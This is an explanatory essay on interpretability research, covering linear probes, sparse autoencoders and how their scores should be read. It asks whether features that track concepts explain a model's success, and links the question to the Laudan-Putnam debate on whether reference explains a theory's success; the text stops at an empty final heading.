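# What finding an internal feature that tracks a concept shows about why a model succeeds

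## What does it mean to explain a model's success by one of its features?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained machine-learning models. Many of its results identify a part of a neural network that is active when a particular concept applies and inactive when it does not. The concept may be that a piece stands on a certain square of a game board, that a site on a protein binds another molecule, or that a sentence is true. One might then explain the network's success by saying that it predicts well because it contains an internal counterpart of the thing it makes predictions about. Whether the finding supports this explanation depends on which fact about the model needs explaining and on exactly what the researchers have shown about the internal part.

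### Networks, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. One example is the tissue classifier that Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) built as a test case in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* Its input is an image of lymph node tissue, 96 by 96 pixels, or about 28,000 colour values. In outline, the network multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the results to another round of the same kind. Each round is a layer, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The activations change from image to image, but the weights stay the same. Near the end, the classifier has reduced the image to 512 activations, which a last layer combines into a probability that the tissue contains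 a metastasis, a secondary growth of a cancer. That last layer is a small example of a readout, the later computation that turns internal activity into an output.

Training sets a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step, so that the outputs on labelled examples move closer to the labels. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, engineers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training doesn't show what any of the 512 numbers has to do with tissue, so it takes research to find out.

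Researchers usually call a meaningful unit inside a model a *feature*, and they apply the word to several different things. The examples in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) include single neurons, directions in activation space, and components of circuits, which are subnetworks responsible for some behaviour. An experimenter can directly change any of these.

A direction in a layer with activations a₁ to aₙ is a list of n fixed coefficients, v₁ to vₙ. The strength of the feature on a given input is the sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ. For example, if the activations are 2, 0 and 3 and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the strength is 3.6. Directions became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a pattern spread over many neurons can match a concept better than any one neuron does. Researchers look for such patterns mostly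 with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

A further and more troublesome ambiguity is whether "feature" refers to something inside the network or something in its input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) treats a feature as a pattern in the input data that some layer encodes, which places it outside the network. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found both uses in well-known interpretability papers. In one of them, "feature" covers both the curve detectors inside an image classifier and the dog heads in the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, resolve this with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation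 is the internal signal or pattern of activity whose function is to carry information. The *content* is the external condition that the vehicle stands for, such as an object, a property, a relation or a proposition. For example, a blue line on a map is a vehicle whose content is the river.

What a model represents (dogs, or just fluffy-looking things?) is a separate question from where and how it represents it (in one neuron, or along a direction?). Answering either question does not settle the other. For example, a researcher may know precisely which direction in a layer matters and still be wrong about what it represents.

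It is simplest to use *feature* for the internal structure that represents something and *concept* for what it represents. Some definitions of *feature* require more. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature of a concept as a structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Anyone who calls something a feature in this sense is already claiming that changing it would change the model's behaviour. For explaining success, it is better to use *feature* for a *proposed* unit of the computation, which leaves its causal role to be tested by experiment.

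### What needs explaining

"The model works" is too vague to explain unless we specify the model, the inputs and the standard of comparison. For example, we can ask why a trained network, with its current weights, is accurate on a particular set of new inputs rather than only as good as guessing or a simpler method.

The tissue classifier shows why each part matters. Pizzochero and Ratti trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital, then scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen metastatic patch above a randomly chosen non-metastatic one. Guessing gives 0.5. On held-out slides from the same hospital, the network averaged 0.98 over five training runs. On 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, it averaged 0.94. The two scores may have different explanations. A network that relied on signs of the first hospital's slide preparation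 could do well on the first test, but those signs would be of little use on the second. A feature that tracked staining might therefore help explain the first score but not the second.

The standard of comparison matters just as much. In weather forecasting, doing better than a coin toss is too easy, since predicting that tomorrow will be like today already does that. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a more demanding comparison. Weyn and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of 32 networks to predict four weather variables on a global grid, using the same kind of data from two earlier moments and some information about topography and solar radiation. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of one of the best conventional models, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The builders used almost no meteorology in making the networks, so this accuracy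 can't be explained by a theory of the weather that they wrote in.

We cannot tell from a high score alone why a model succeeds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the model has identified a causal structure, it has captured a stable but unexplained correlation, or it has exploited an accidental regularity in its training data. Testing on new inputs of the right kind can make the third possibility less likely, but it does much less to distinguish between the first two.

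Training made the network accurate, but saying so doesn't explain what makes this particular network succeed. Philosophers of science met the same confusion in a debate about why scientific theories succeed. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that the success of current theories is no miracle, because theories compete fiercely and "only the successful theories survive". Park, in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, argues that selection helps explain why we have successful theories, but not why a particular theory is successful. According to Park, the theory survived because it made true predictions, so its survival can't explain why it made them.

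Jarrett Leplin drew an analogy with tennis in 1997. The severity of the qualifying rounds explains why the Wimbledon finalists, whoever they are, are excellent players, but not why these two particular people play so well. Explaining that would involve their serve, footwork and nerve. *Antirealist Explanations of the Success of Science* agrees with Leplin that van Fraassen's account is not the kind of explanation the debate calls for. According to *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science*, Wray sees the selectionist explanation and the appeal to truth as rivals, while Lee sees them as complementary.

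Pizzochero and Ratti describe training a neural network as selecting one setting of the weights from all those the architecture allows. Suppose a random number generator had happened to produce the same setting. There would have been no training or selection, but the network would still score 0.94 on the second hospital's slides. So the explanation of its accuracy, as opposed to how anyone came to have the network, has to lie in what those weights compute and how that computation fits the inputs.

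Selection accounts contain part of this second explanation. Van Fraassen says the theories that survive are the ones that "latched on to actual regularities in nature", and Pizzochero and Ratti hold that a network succeeds where the patterns it was selected on in training recur. Both remarks describe what the theory or network is like now, but not how it works. An explanation by features is supposed to fill that gap.

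### Four claims about a feature

Suppose a box forecasts each morning whether it will rain the next day. It contains several instruments and a system of levers, which move a flag on top to RAIN or DRY. It rains in this town on three days in ten, so a box that always showed DRY would be right 70% of the time. This box is right 85% of the time. An engineer opens it and finds a barometer among the instruments. Saying that the barometer explains the extra fifteen percentage points could mean at least four different things.

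The weakest claim is that the barometer *tracks* air pressure. In the weather the engineer has observed, the needle goes up and down with the pressure. This is a correlation, and many things correlate with pressure. Suppose a workman left a sealed bag of crisps in the box. The bag swells when the pressure drops, and with care one could read the pressure from it.

Referring to air pressure involves more than tracking it. If the barometer *refers* to the pressure, it stands for the pressure and can be right or wrong about it, so a needle stuck at "high" during a storm gives a false reading. A bag that leaks and stays flat during the same storm doesn't give a false reading, because the bag can track the pressure without referring to it.

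It is much harder to say what makes the difference in a network. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, discusses an activation pattern that responds to horses and occasionally to a cow seen at night. If the pattern means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night", and we cannot call its response to the cow a mistake. The philosopher proposes that the pattern's meaning depends on its function. A heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and a pattern might likewise be for indicating horses if training optimised it to do that. Training history, which was not needed to explain accuracy, may therefore help fix what the pattern refers to. A commenter on the dialogue rejects this proposal and locates the mistake in the bad predictions that follow, such as what one will see on pointing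 a torch at the animal. The issue remains open, and correlation alone does not settle it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly demands that anyone who finds "representations" in networks say what fixes their content and what function they serve, so that they are not reduced to mere correlations.

The next claim is that the box *relies on* the barometer. We can test this by pushing the needle and watching the flag. If lowering the needle makes RAIN more likely, as it should if the needle stands for pressure, then the box relies on the barometer. But the maker may have bolted a working barometer to the inside wall and never connected it to a lever. It would still refer to the pressure, and its readings might always be correct, but it would have no effect on the forecast.

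The last claim is that the barometer *explains the accuracy* of the box. Suppose the lever is connected and the needle pushes the flag in the proper direction, but so faintly that it decides the forecast only on the few days a year when the other instruments are evenly split. Suppose also that on those days the flag is right no more often with the barometer than without it. If the needle is then held still for a year, the box still scores 85%. The box relies on the barometer, but the fifteen points come from something else, such as a humidity gauge. The barometer would explain them only if the box were right on many days because the needle matched the pressure on those days.

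These claims are not cumulative. A connected barometer with a stuck needle no longer tracks anything, but it still refers to the pressure, and the box still relies on it. Success may not even require reference. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, suggest that the accuracy of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network, could rest on what they call quasi-representations: internal entities that would count as representations if they were about something. A bag of crisps glued to the right lever would be one. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, likewise sets several conditions for understanding: a system understands a property of its target when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably coupled to the target and supports reliable prediction.

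*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that networks often play the role of theories in science. Like a network, a theory can refer to the right things and still describe them incorrectly. An astronomy in which the Sun circles the Earth, for example, refers to two real bodies but is false about how they move. Since Larry Laudan attacked the idea in 1981, philosophers have disputed whether successful reference explains successful prediction, and the same question arises for a network whose features stand for the right things.

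## How are features that track a concept found, and what do the scores measure?

Researchers usually find a feature for a particular concept by training a probe on examples labelled with that concept. If they do not know which concepts to look for, they usually train a sparse autoencoder and then try to work out what each of its features tracks. With either method, the evidence that a feature tracks a concept is normally a score, and the same feature can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

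### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates the probability that a concept applies from a layer's activations, h:

p(concept | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a direction, w·h is the strength of the feature, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the earlier example the strength was 3.6. If b is −1.6, w·h + b is 2, and the probe gives the concept a probability of 0.88.

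To train the probe, the researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities come close to the labels. The network's weights stay fixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They mostly used the Google language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text. They trained each probe on at most 1,024 examples and tested it on others.

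### One feature, several verdicts

Suppose a concept holds for 1% of inputs, and a feature fires on 90% of those inputs and 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs, the feature fires on 90 of the 100 where the concept holds and on 99 of the other 9,900. So only 90 of its 189 firings, or 48%, are correct.

The table gives this feature's scores on ordinary inputs and on a test set in which half the inputs have the concept. In both, the feature fires on 90% of inputs with the concept and 1% of those without it.

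| Score | Concept in 1% of inputs | Concept in half of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all inputs on which firing and concept agree | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Recall: share of concept inputs on which the feature fires | 90% | 90% |
| Precision: share of firings that are correct | 48% | 99% |
| AUC: chance of ranking an input with the concept above one without, counting ties as half | 0.945 | 0.945 |
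| F1: a combination (the harmonic mean) of precision and recall | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Overlap: inputs with both firing and concept, divided by inputs with either | 0.45 | 0.89 |

An accuracy of 98.9% is lower than the 99% that a feature that never fired would score. AUC, which Kantamneni and colleagues used and which was also used for the tissue classifier, is better because it would give the silent feature only 0.5. But AUC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so it can be high even when most firings on ordinary inputs are wrong. Precision shows this problem, but only if the test set contains the concept about as rarely as ordinary inputs do. The claim that a feature is active when, *and only when*, a concept applies requires both high recall and high precision.

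Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the correct concept for a neuron and made it too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many, or too narrow by removing half its inputs at random. A usable score should fall in both cases. If a neuron perfectly matches a concept found in one input in 10,000, doubling the number of inputs the concept covers lowers the overlap score from 1 to 0.5, but lowers accuracy by only 0.0001. Accuracy and AUC failed the tests, while overlap, F1, correlation and two other scores passed.

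The most common check, which is to see whether a description fits the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, also failed. It measures only precision (Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of the firing). In their example, a neuron fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" fits every picture that activates the neuron, but so does "animal". Ruling out "animal" requires looking at the animals that don't activate it.

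### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations alone, without labelled examples. Its encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of numbers, z, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and these directions are the proposed features. The matching entry of z is the strength of the feature on a given input. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

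loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets its weight. In one experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 2,304 activations of a layer in Gemma-2-2B as combinations of 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

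The penalty applies to the sizes of the entries of z. Penalising the number of active features would be more natural, but a small change to the weights rarely alters that number, so training would get no signal about which way to move. With a penalty on sizes, though, training could lower the penalty without switching any features off, by making every entry of z tiny and every column of W_dec long. Builders usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at 1, as Barez and colleagues explain. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

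According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks encode more concepts than a layer has activations by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions. This works if only a few of the concepts apply at once. An autoencoder that rebuilds the activations from a few directions might therefore recover the directions the network uses.

Korznikov and colleagues checked this on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, which keeps exactly the k largest entries, found 99.9%. When the researchers made some directions much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four designs accounted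 for 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong directions, though these percentages may not carry over to real activations, which are not sums of random directions.

### Labels written by a language model

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and they come without names, so researchers have a language model label them. In the method Chanin (2026) describes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, one model writes a label for a feature, and a second model uses the label to predict whether the feature will fire on text the first model did not see. The label's score measures how good these predictions are. In an older version, the second model predicts how strongly the feature fires, and the score is the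 correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

This score also depends on the choice of test inputs. To save money, researchers often test a label on a mixture of the strongest activations and random text. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passes their tests on ordinary samples but fails on such mixtures, because it stops penalising labels that are too broad. A rare concept hardly ever appears in the random text, so the sample contains few cases where the concept applies but the feature is inactive.

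Individual labels can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone searching the labels for a feature about Italy would have missed it.

A good label score is also weak evidence that training an autoencoder has discovered anything. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders in which they froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from random starting points. These scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The labels may well have been accurate, since a direction chosen nearly at random can still correlate with something recognisable. Researchers have even found interpretable features in untrained networks. So a good score may support the claim that a feature tracks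 a concept, but it is little evidence about whether the feature is a unit of the network's own computation.

### Did the probe learn the concept itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score may partly reflect what it learned from them rather than a feature in the network. Suppose a probe is trained to identify each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. If the activations preserve which word it is, a flexible probe could learn from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun and "ran" a verb, and score well even if the network had no feature for nouns.

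Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. "Dog" might always get the tag for an adverb. Since the tags follow no rule of grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. The measure they proposed is

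selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained on activations from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, which gives a selectivity, the difference between the two, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech but far better at memorising random tags. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real parts of speech hardly changed, but selectivity rose to 16.6.

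Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about where a network stores something. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words were easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks rest on a doubtful assumption, that the probe learns random labels without any help from the activations. Its own method, which extracts the tags by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because a random tag depends only on the identity of the word, and activations that preserve word identity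 already contain much of the information needed to predict the tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the concept was learned by the probe and is not in the activations, but it does not prove this.

Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

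An autoencoder is trained without the labels, so it can't memorise them. The labels are used afterwards, when a researcher searches 73,728 features for the one that best matches a concept. With few examples, some feature will match by luck. Testing the chosen feature on fresh examples guards against this.

### Which of several correlated concepts?

Even if the probe has memorised nothing and the score is high on fresh inputs, the score may not show which concept the feature tracks. Every score in the table compares the inputs on which the feature fires with the inputs to which the concept applies, so two concepts that apply to exactly the same test inputs get the same score, however different they are.

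*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network trained to recognise scenes. Other researchers had concluded that it learned the concept "airplane" to recognise hangars and airfields, because the part of the picture that most activated a neuron matched the part that an image-labelling program marked as an airplane. But the network might be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at examples never fixes what a word refers to, since the same examples always fit several meanings. The image-labelling program also has a fixed list of concepts, so if the right one is missing, the best match will be wrong. Van Fraassen had raised the same problem for scientific theories in his "bad lot" argument.

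Knowing the task doesn't settle the matter either. As Freiesleben points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a network could tell sweaters from shoes in many different ways, and the shapes that define them are only one. The tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues contain real cases of such substitutes:

- One feature separated texts written by ChatGPT from texts written by people with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.
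- The best single feature for telling whether a historical figure was male fired on references to women. Among named people, not being a woman is nearly the same as being a man, but on a text about bridges the two come apart.
- A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

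As in the last case, experimenters can narrow down the candidate concepts by finding inputs that fit some but not others, and checking which concept the feature follows. The translations rule out "any mention of a living room". Räz similarly recommends combining several methods and building synthetic datasets, in which the experimenter can separate properties that normally occur together. Each such test removes some candidates, but there are always others that the inputs tried so far don't distinguish.

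Whether the living-room feature makes a mistake in French depends on what it refers to, as with the pattern that responds to horses and to a cow at night. The same is true of the 99 wrong firings in the table. If the feature stands for something broader that holds for all 189 inputs, none of the 99 was a false alarm. Precision and recall can be calculated only after someone has decided what the feature refers to, so they can't settle that question. Freiesleben requires more than coactivation for a part of a model to represent a concept. Removing or altering that part must also change the role the concept plays in the prediction, and testing this takes an intervention.

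### Autoencoders against plain probes

If autoencoders recovered a network's own concepts, their features should be useful inputs for probes, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by simulating a practitioner who chose among five ordinary methods, then adding autoencoder-based probes to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes also did not improve average performance when data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

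An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoders on one dataset, using probes that took a feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing autoencoders with a weak baseline.

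These results remove one argument for thinking that the features are the concepts the network really uses, though the features may still be useful for exploration, where nobody has yet named a concept to probe for. The benchmarks meant to supply better arguments also have problems. Chanin audited the standard set and found two scores that got worse as an autoencoder received more training, which would imply that an untrained one is better. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish slightly different versions of one design, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The most dependable test of overall quality was a version of the 113 probing tasks, which measures how well a few features track labelled concepts.

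The features also depend on the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting values, often share fewer than half their features. A newer method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) is more consistent from run to run and nearly matches the best autoencoders on the probing tasks. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the features are right, since a method could return the same wrong answer every time.

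The size of the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. In a larger autoencoder, a feature for "bank" may split into "investment bank" and "river bank". According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger autoencoders may learn narrower, composite concepts only because these make their descriptions sparser. For example, suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, all perpendicular and of length 1. To describe a blue square with these six features, an autoencoder activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only "blue square" at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so the loss is lower with nine features even though the network uses six.

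In a related fault called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over part of the general feature's direction. The general feature then has poor recall because of the autoencoder, not the network.

### Does everything run through features?

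The effort to catalogue features rests on an assumption sometimes called the *strong feature hypothesis*, which is that a network's whole computation runs through features that are each a direction standing for one concept people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue would completely describe the model. A weaker hypothesis is that some concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker hypothesis in the success of linear probes and in experiments that change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along one direction. Their evidence against the strong hypothesis is that some features interact in non-linear ways, some algorithms rely on non-linear transformations, and some features are spread over several interacting subspaces.

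There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis in principle. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and that counter may be a direction in activation space. But it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so looking at examples that strongly activate it would not reveal its role. Dropping the requirement that people can understand each feature would save part of the hypothesis, but a catalogue of features that nobody can interpret would not explain much.

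The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program may always move its knights legally because of how its parts work together, with nothing inside it that stands for the rule. If every piece of knowledge needed its own representation, the system would also need to know how to use that representation, which would require another one, and so on without end. At some point, part of the system must work correctly without using a representation. So a network may have an ability even if a search finds no feature for the corresponding concept. Finding a feature also doesn't explain how the network detects the concept. A network with a feature that fires on Arabic text might recognise Arabic through a grasp of grammar or only from a list of the letters.

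## Does it explain a scientific theory's success that its terms refer?

Scientific theories often predict what people can observe by describing things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons or the curvature of space-time. Scientific realists hold that the most successful of these theories are at least roughly true and that the things they describe exist. Their best-known argument, the no miracles argument, is that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, applies this argument to electrons. If electrons exist, a natural explanation of why theories about them predict so well is that the theories are partly true accounts of how electrons behave.

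Putnam drew on unpublished work by Richard Boyd, who turned realism into two empirical hypotheses: the terms of a mature science typically refer, and its laws are typically approximately true. If Boyd was right, reference helps explain why science succeeds. Laudan began a dispute over how much of that success reference explains, and whether it explains any of it unless the theory is also approximately true.

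### How reference might help

Boyd's explanation is about how scientists find good theories. Suppose a physicist wants to replace a theory that works well but makes some false predictions. If she believes that its terms refer and its laws are nearly true, she will consider only new theories whose terms refer to the same things and whose laws are nearly the same wherever the old ones worked. This rules out most candidates and, if her belief is correct, it rules out the wrong ones and improves her chances. If she knew only that the old theory predicted well, she would just need a new theory that makes the same correct predictions, and many more theories would qualify. Putnam credits this cautious strategy with discoveries from Neptune to the positron.

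Like van Fraassen's appeal to selection, this explains at most why we have successful theories, not why a particular theory predicts well. The no miracles argument also covers particular theories, and most of the later dispute is about them.

Putnam allows a term to refer to something that only roughly fits the theory's description. Nothing exactly fits the description of an electron in Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom. But some particles have the charge and mass Bohr described and cause many of the effects he used electrons to explain, so Putnam counts Bohr as having referred to them. He calls this the principle of benefit of the doubt. Without it, we might have to say that no theoretical term from fifty years ago referred to anything, and then today's terms probably don't either. But Putnam thinks nothing comes close enough to fitting the description of phlogiston, a substance chemists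 once thought burning bodies gave off, or of the ether, a medium physicists thought filled space and carried light.

### Laudan's four theses

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, broke the claim about reference into four theses:

- **S1:** The theories of the advanced sciences are successful.
- **S2:** If a theory's central terms refer, the theory will be successful.
- **S3:** If a theory is successful, it is reasonable to infer that its central terms refer.
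- **S4:** The central terms of theories in the mature sciences all refer.

S2 is meant to explain why mature sciences succeed. If theories with referring terms succeed, and the terms of mature sciences refer (S4), then the success of those sciences is no surprise. S3 says that success is a sign of reference, so it is meant to make their success evidence that their terms refer.

Laudan accepts only S1. He counts a theory as successful if it has led to confirmed predictions, explained things in a variety of contexts and covered a broad range of phenomena. A much stricter standard would not help realists, because most of science might fail to meet it, leaving little success to explain.

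### Theories that refer and fail

S2 is false if theories about real things sometimes fail badly, and Laudan gives three examples. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory of chemistry did so poorly that most chemists abandoned it for a theory of affinities, which stayed closer to what they could observe. William Prout proposed that the atoms of heavy elements are made of hydrogen atoms, and for most of the nineteenth century the evidence seemed to refute him. Chlorine, for example, has an atomic weight about 35.5 times that of hydrogen, but Prout's theory required a whole number. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move sideways was unsuccessful for some thirty years, and it became the orthodox view in the 1960s and 1970s only after major changes.

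By Putnam's standard, all three theories referred to things that exist. They failed because of what their supporters said about those things, such as how atoms combine or what moves a continent.

A realist could make the weaker claim that theories whose terms refer *usually* succeed. Laudan's argument against this doesn't rely on historical examples. Given any set of referring terms, we can build as many failing theories as we like by negating true statements. For example, "copper does not conduct electricity" is about the same metal and the same property as "copper conducts electricity", but it is wrong about every copper wire.

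One might object that a set of denials is not a real theory, because nothing connects its statements. Laudan replies with examples of unsuccessful theories from the history of science. People proposed many inadequate atomic theories in the two thousand years before a successful one appeared. There were also unsuccessful wave theories of light before the 1820s, unsuccessful kinetic theories of heat in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and unsuccessful developmental theories of the embryo before the late nineteenth century.

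The argument from negation shows conclusively that reference cannot be what makes a statement predict correctly and its denial incorrectly, since both have the same referring terms. It is less convincing about whether referring theories usually succeed, because nobody would propose most of the theories that one could build by negation. To settle that, we would need to know how often the referring theories that scientists did propose succeeded, and whether non-referring ones succeeded less often. Laudan gives examples but not these rates, which a probabilistic version of the no miracles argument would need.

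### Theories that succeed without referring

Laudan's examples against S3 come mostly from the physics and chemistry of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when scientists explained a great deal by invisible fluids. They used an electrical fluid to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract each other and how a Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, behaves. They used caloric, a fluid of heat, to explain how heat spreads by conduction and radiation. Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in the ether explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. It also implied, surprisingly but correctly, that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre.

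According to current physics, none of these fluids exists, yet Laudan finds it hard to think of more successful theories from the period. Atomic theories were much less successful, even though their central term did refer. His longer list of successful theories with non-referring terms includes the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the humoral theory of medicine and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy.

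Laudan thinks realists give up too much if they claim only that *some* of a successful theory's central terms refer. Realists such as Boyd had argued that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including the parts about unobservable things. If the evidence supports only some parts, a well-tested theory may still be wrong about its deepest claims. Realists also lose their reason for insisting that new theories keep the referents of old ones, and Boyd's explanation of scientific progress depended on new theories doing so. Laudan doubts that scientists ever followed such a rule. As far as he knows, nobody criticised the wave theory of light for abandoning the mechanisms of the particle theory.

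### Why inferring reference does not explain success

Even if realists could explain away all these cases, so that success was a reliable sign of reference, reference still might not explain success. Everyone who wins a lottery has a ticket, so we can infer from a win that the winner had one. But most people with tickets lose, so having a ticket doesn't explain why this person won and others didn't. Similarly, S3 could be true even if most referring theories failed. Laudan concludes that S3 gives realists no explanation of success, whether or not it is true.

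He may be asking too much of explanations. Most heavy smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking explains many of the cases that occur, because it makes the disease more likely and we know something about how. To explain scientific success in a similar way, we would have to say how reference makes success more likely. S3 only lets us infer one from the other.

The obvious answer is that reference helps explain a theory's success because truth requires it. A theory predicts well because it is true or nearly true, and it can't be nearly true about electrons if there are no electrons. Laudan describes reference in this account as "piggy-backed" on approximate truth, and says that if this is the only connection, the link between reference and success is extremely weak.

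Laudan also doubts that approximate truth explains success. A completely true theory has only true consequences, so its predictions must be right. An approximately true theory also has some false consequences, and these may be the ones that people test. On one well-known definition, in the spirit of Karl Popper, a theory T is approximately true if

Ct_T(T) ≫ Ct_F(T)

where Ct_T(T) is the number of true statements that follow from T, and Ct_F(T) is the number of false ones. To keep the numbers small, suppose that 1,000 statements follow from a theory and 950 of them are true. If researchers have tested 20 predictions and all 20 are among the 50 false statements, the theory is approximately true by this definition but has failed every test.

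A theory may also succeed and refer to real things without being nearly true. Before the 1960s, many successful geological theories denied that continents move sideways. Their terms apparently referred to real things, but Laudan can't think of a sense in which their claims about fixed continents were nearly true.

These examples count against explaining a theory's success by its overall truth, but the truth of some of its claims could still explain it. A prediction usually depends on only some of a theory's claims. A geologist who predicts where a layer of rock will reappear on the other side of a valley may never use the assumption that continents stay still. If the claims she uses are true, they can explain her success, even if the rest of her geology is wrong.

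### Making reference easier

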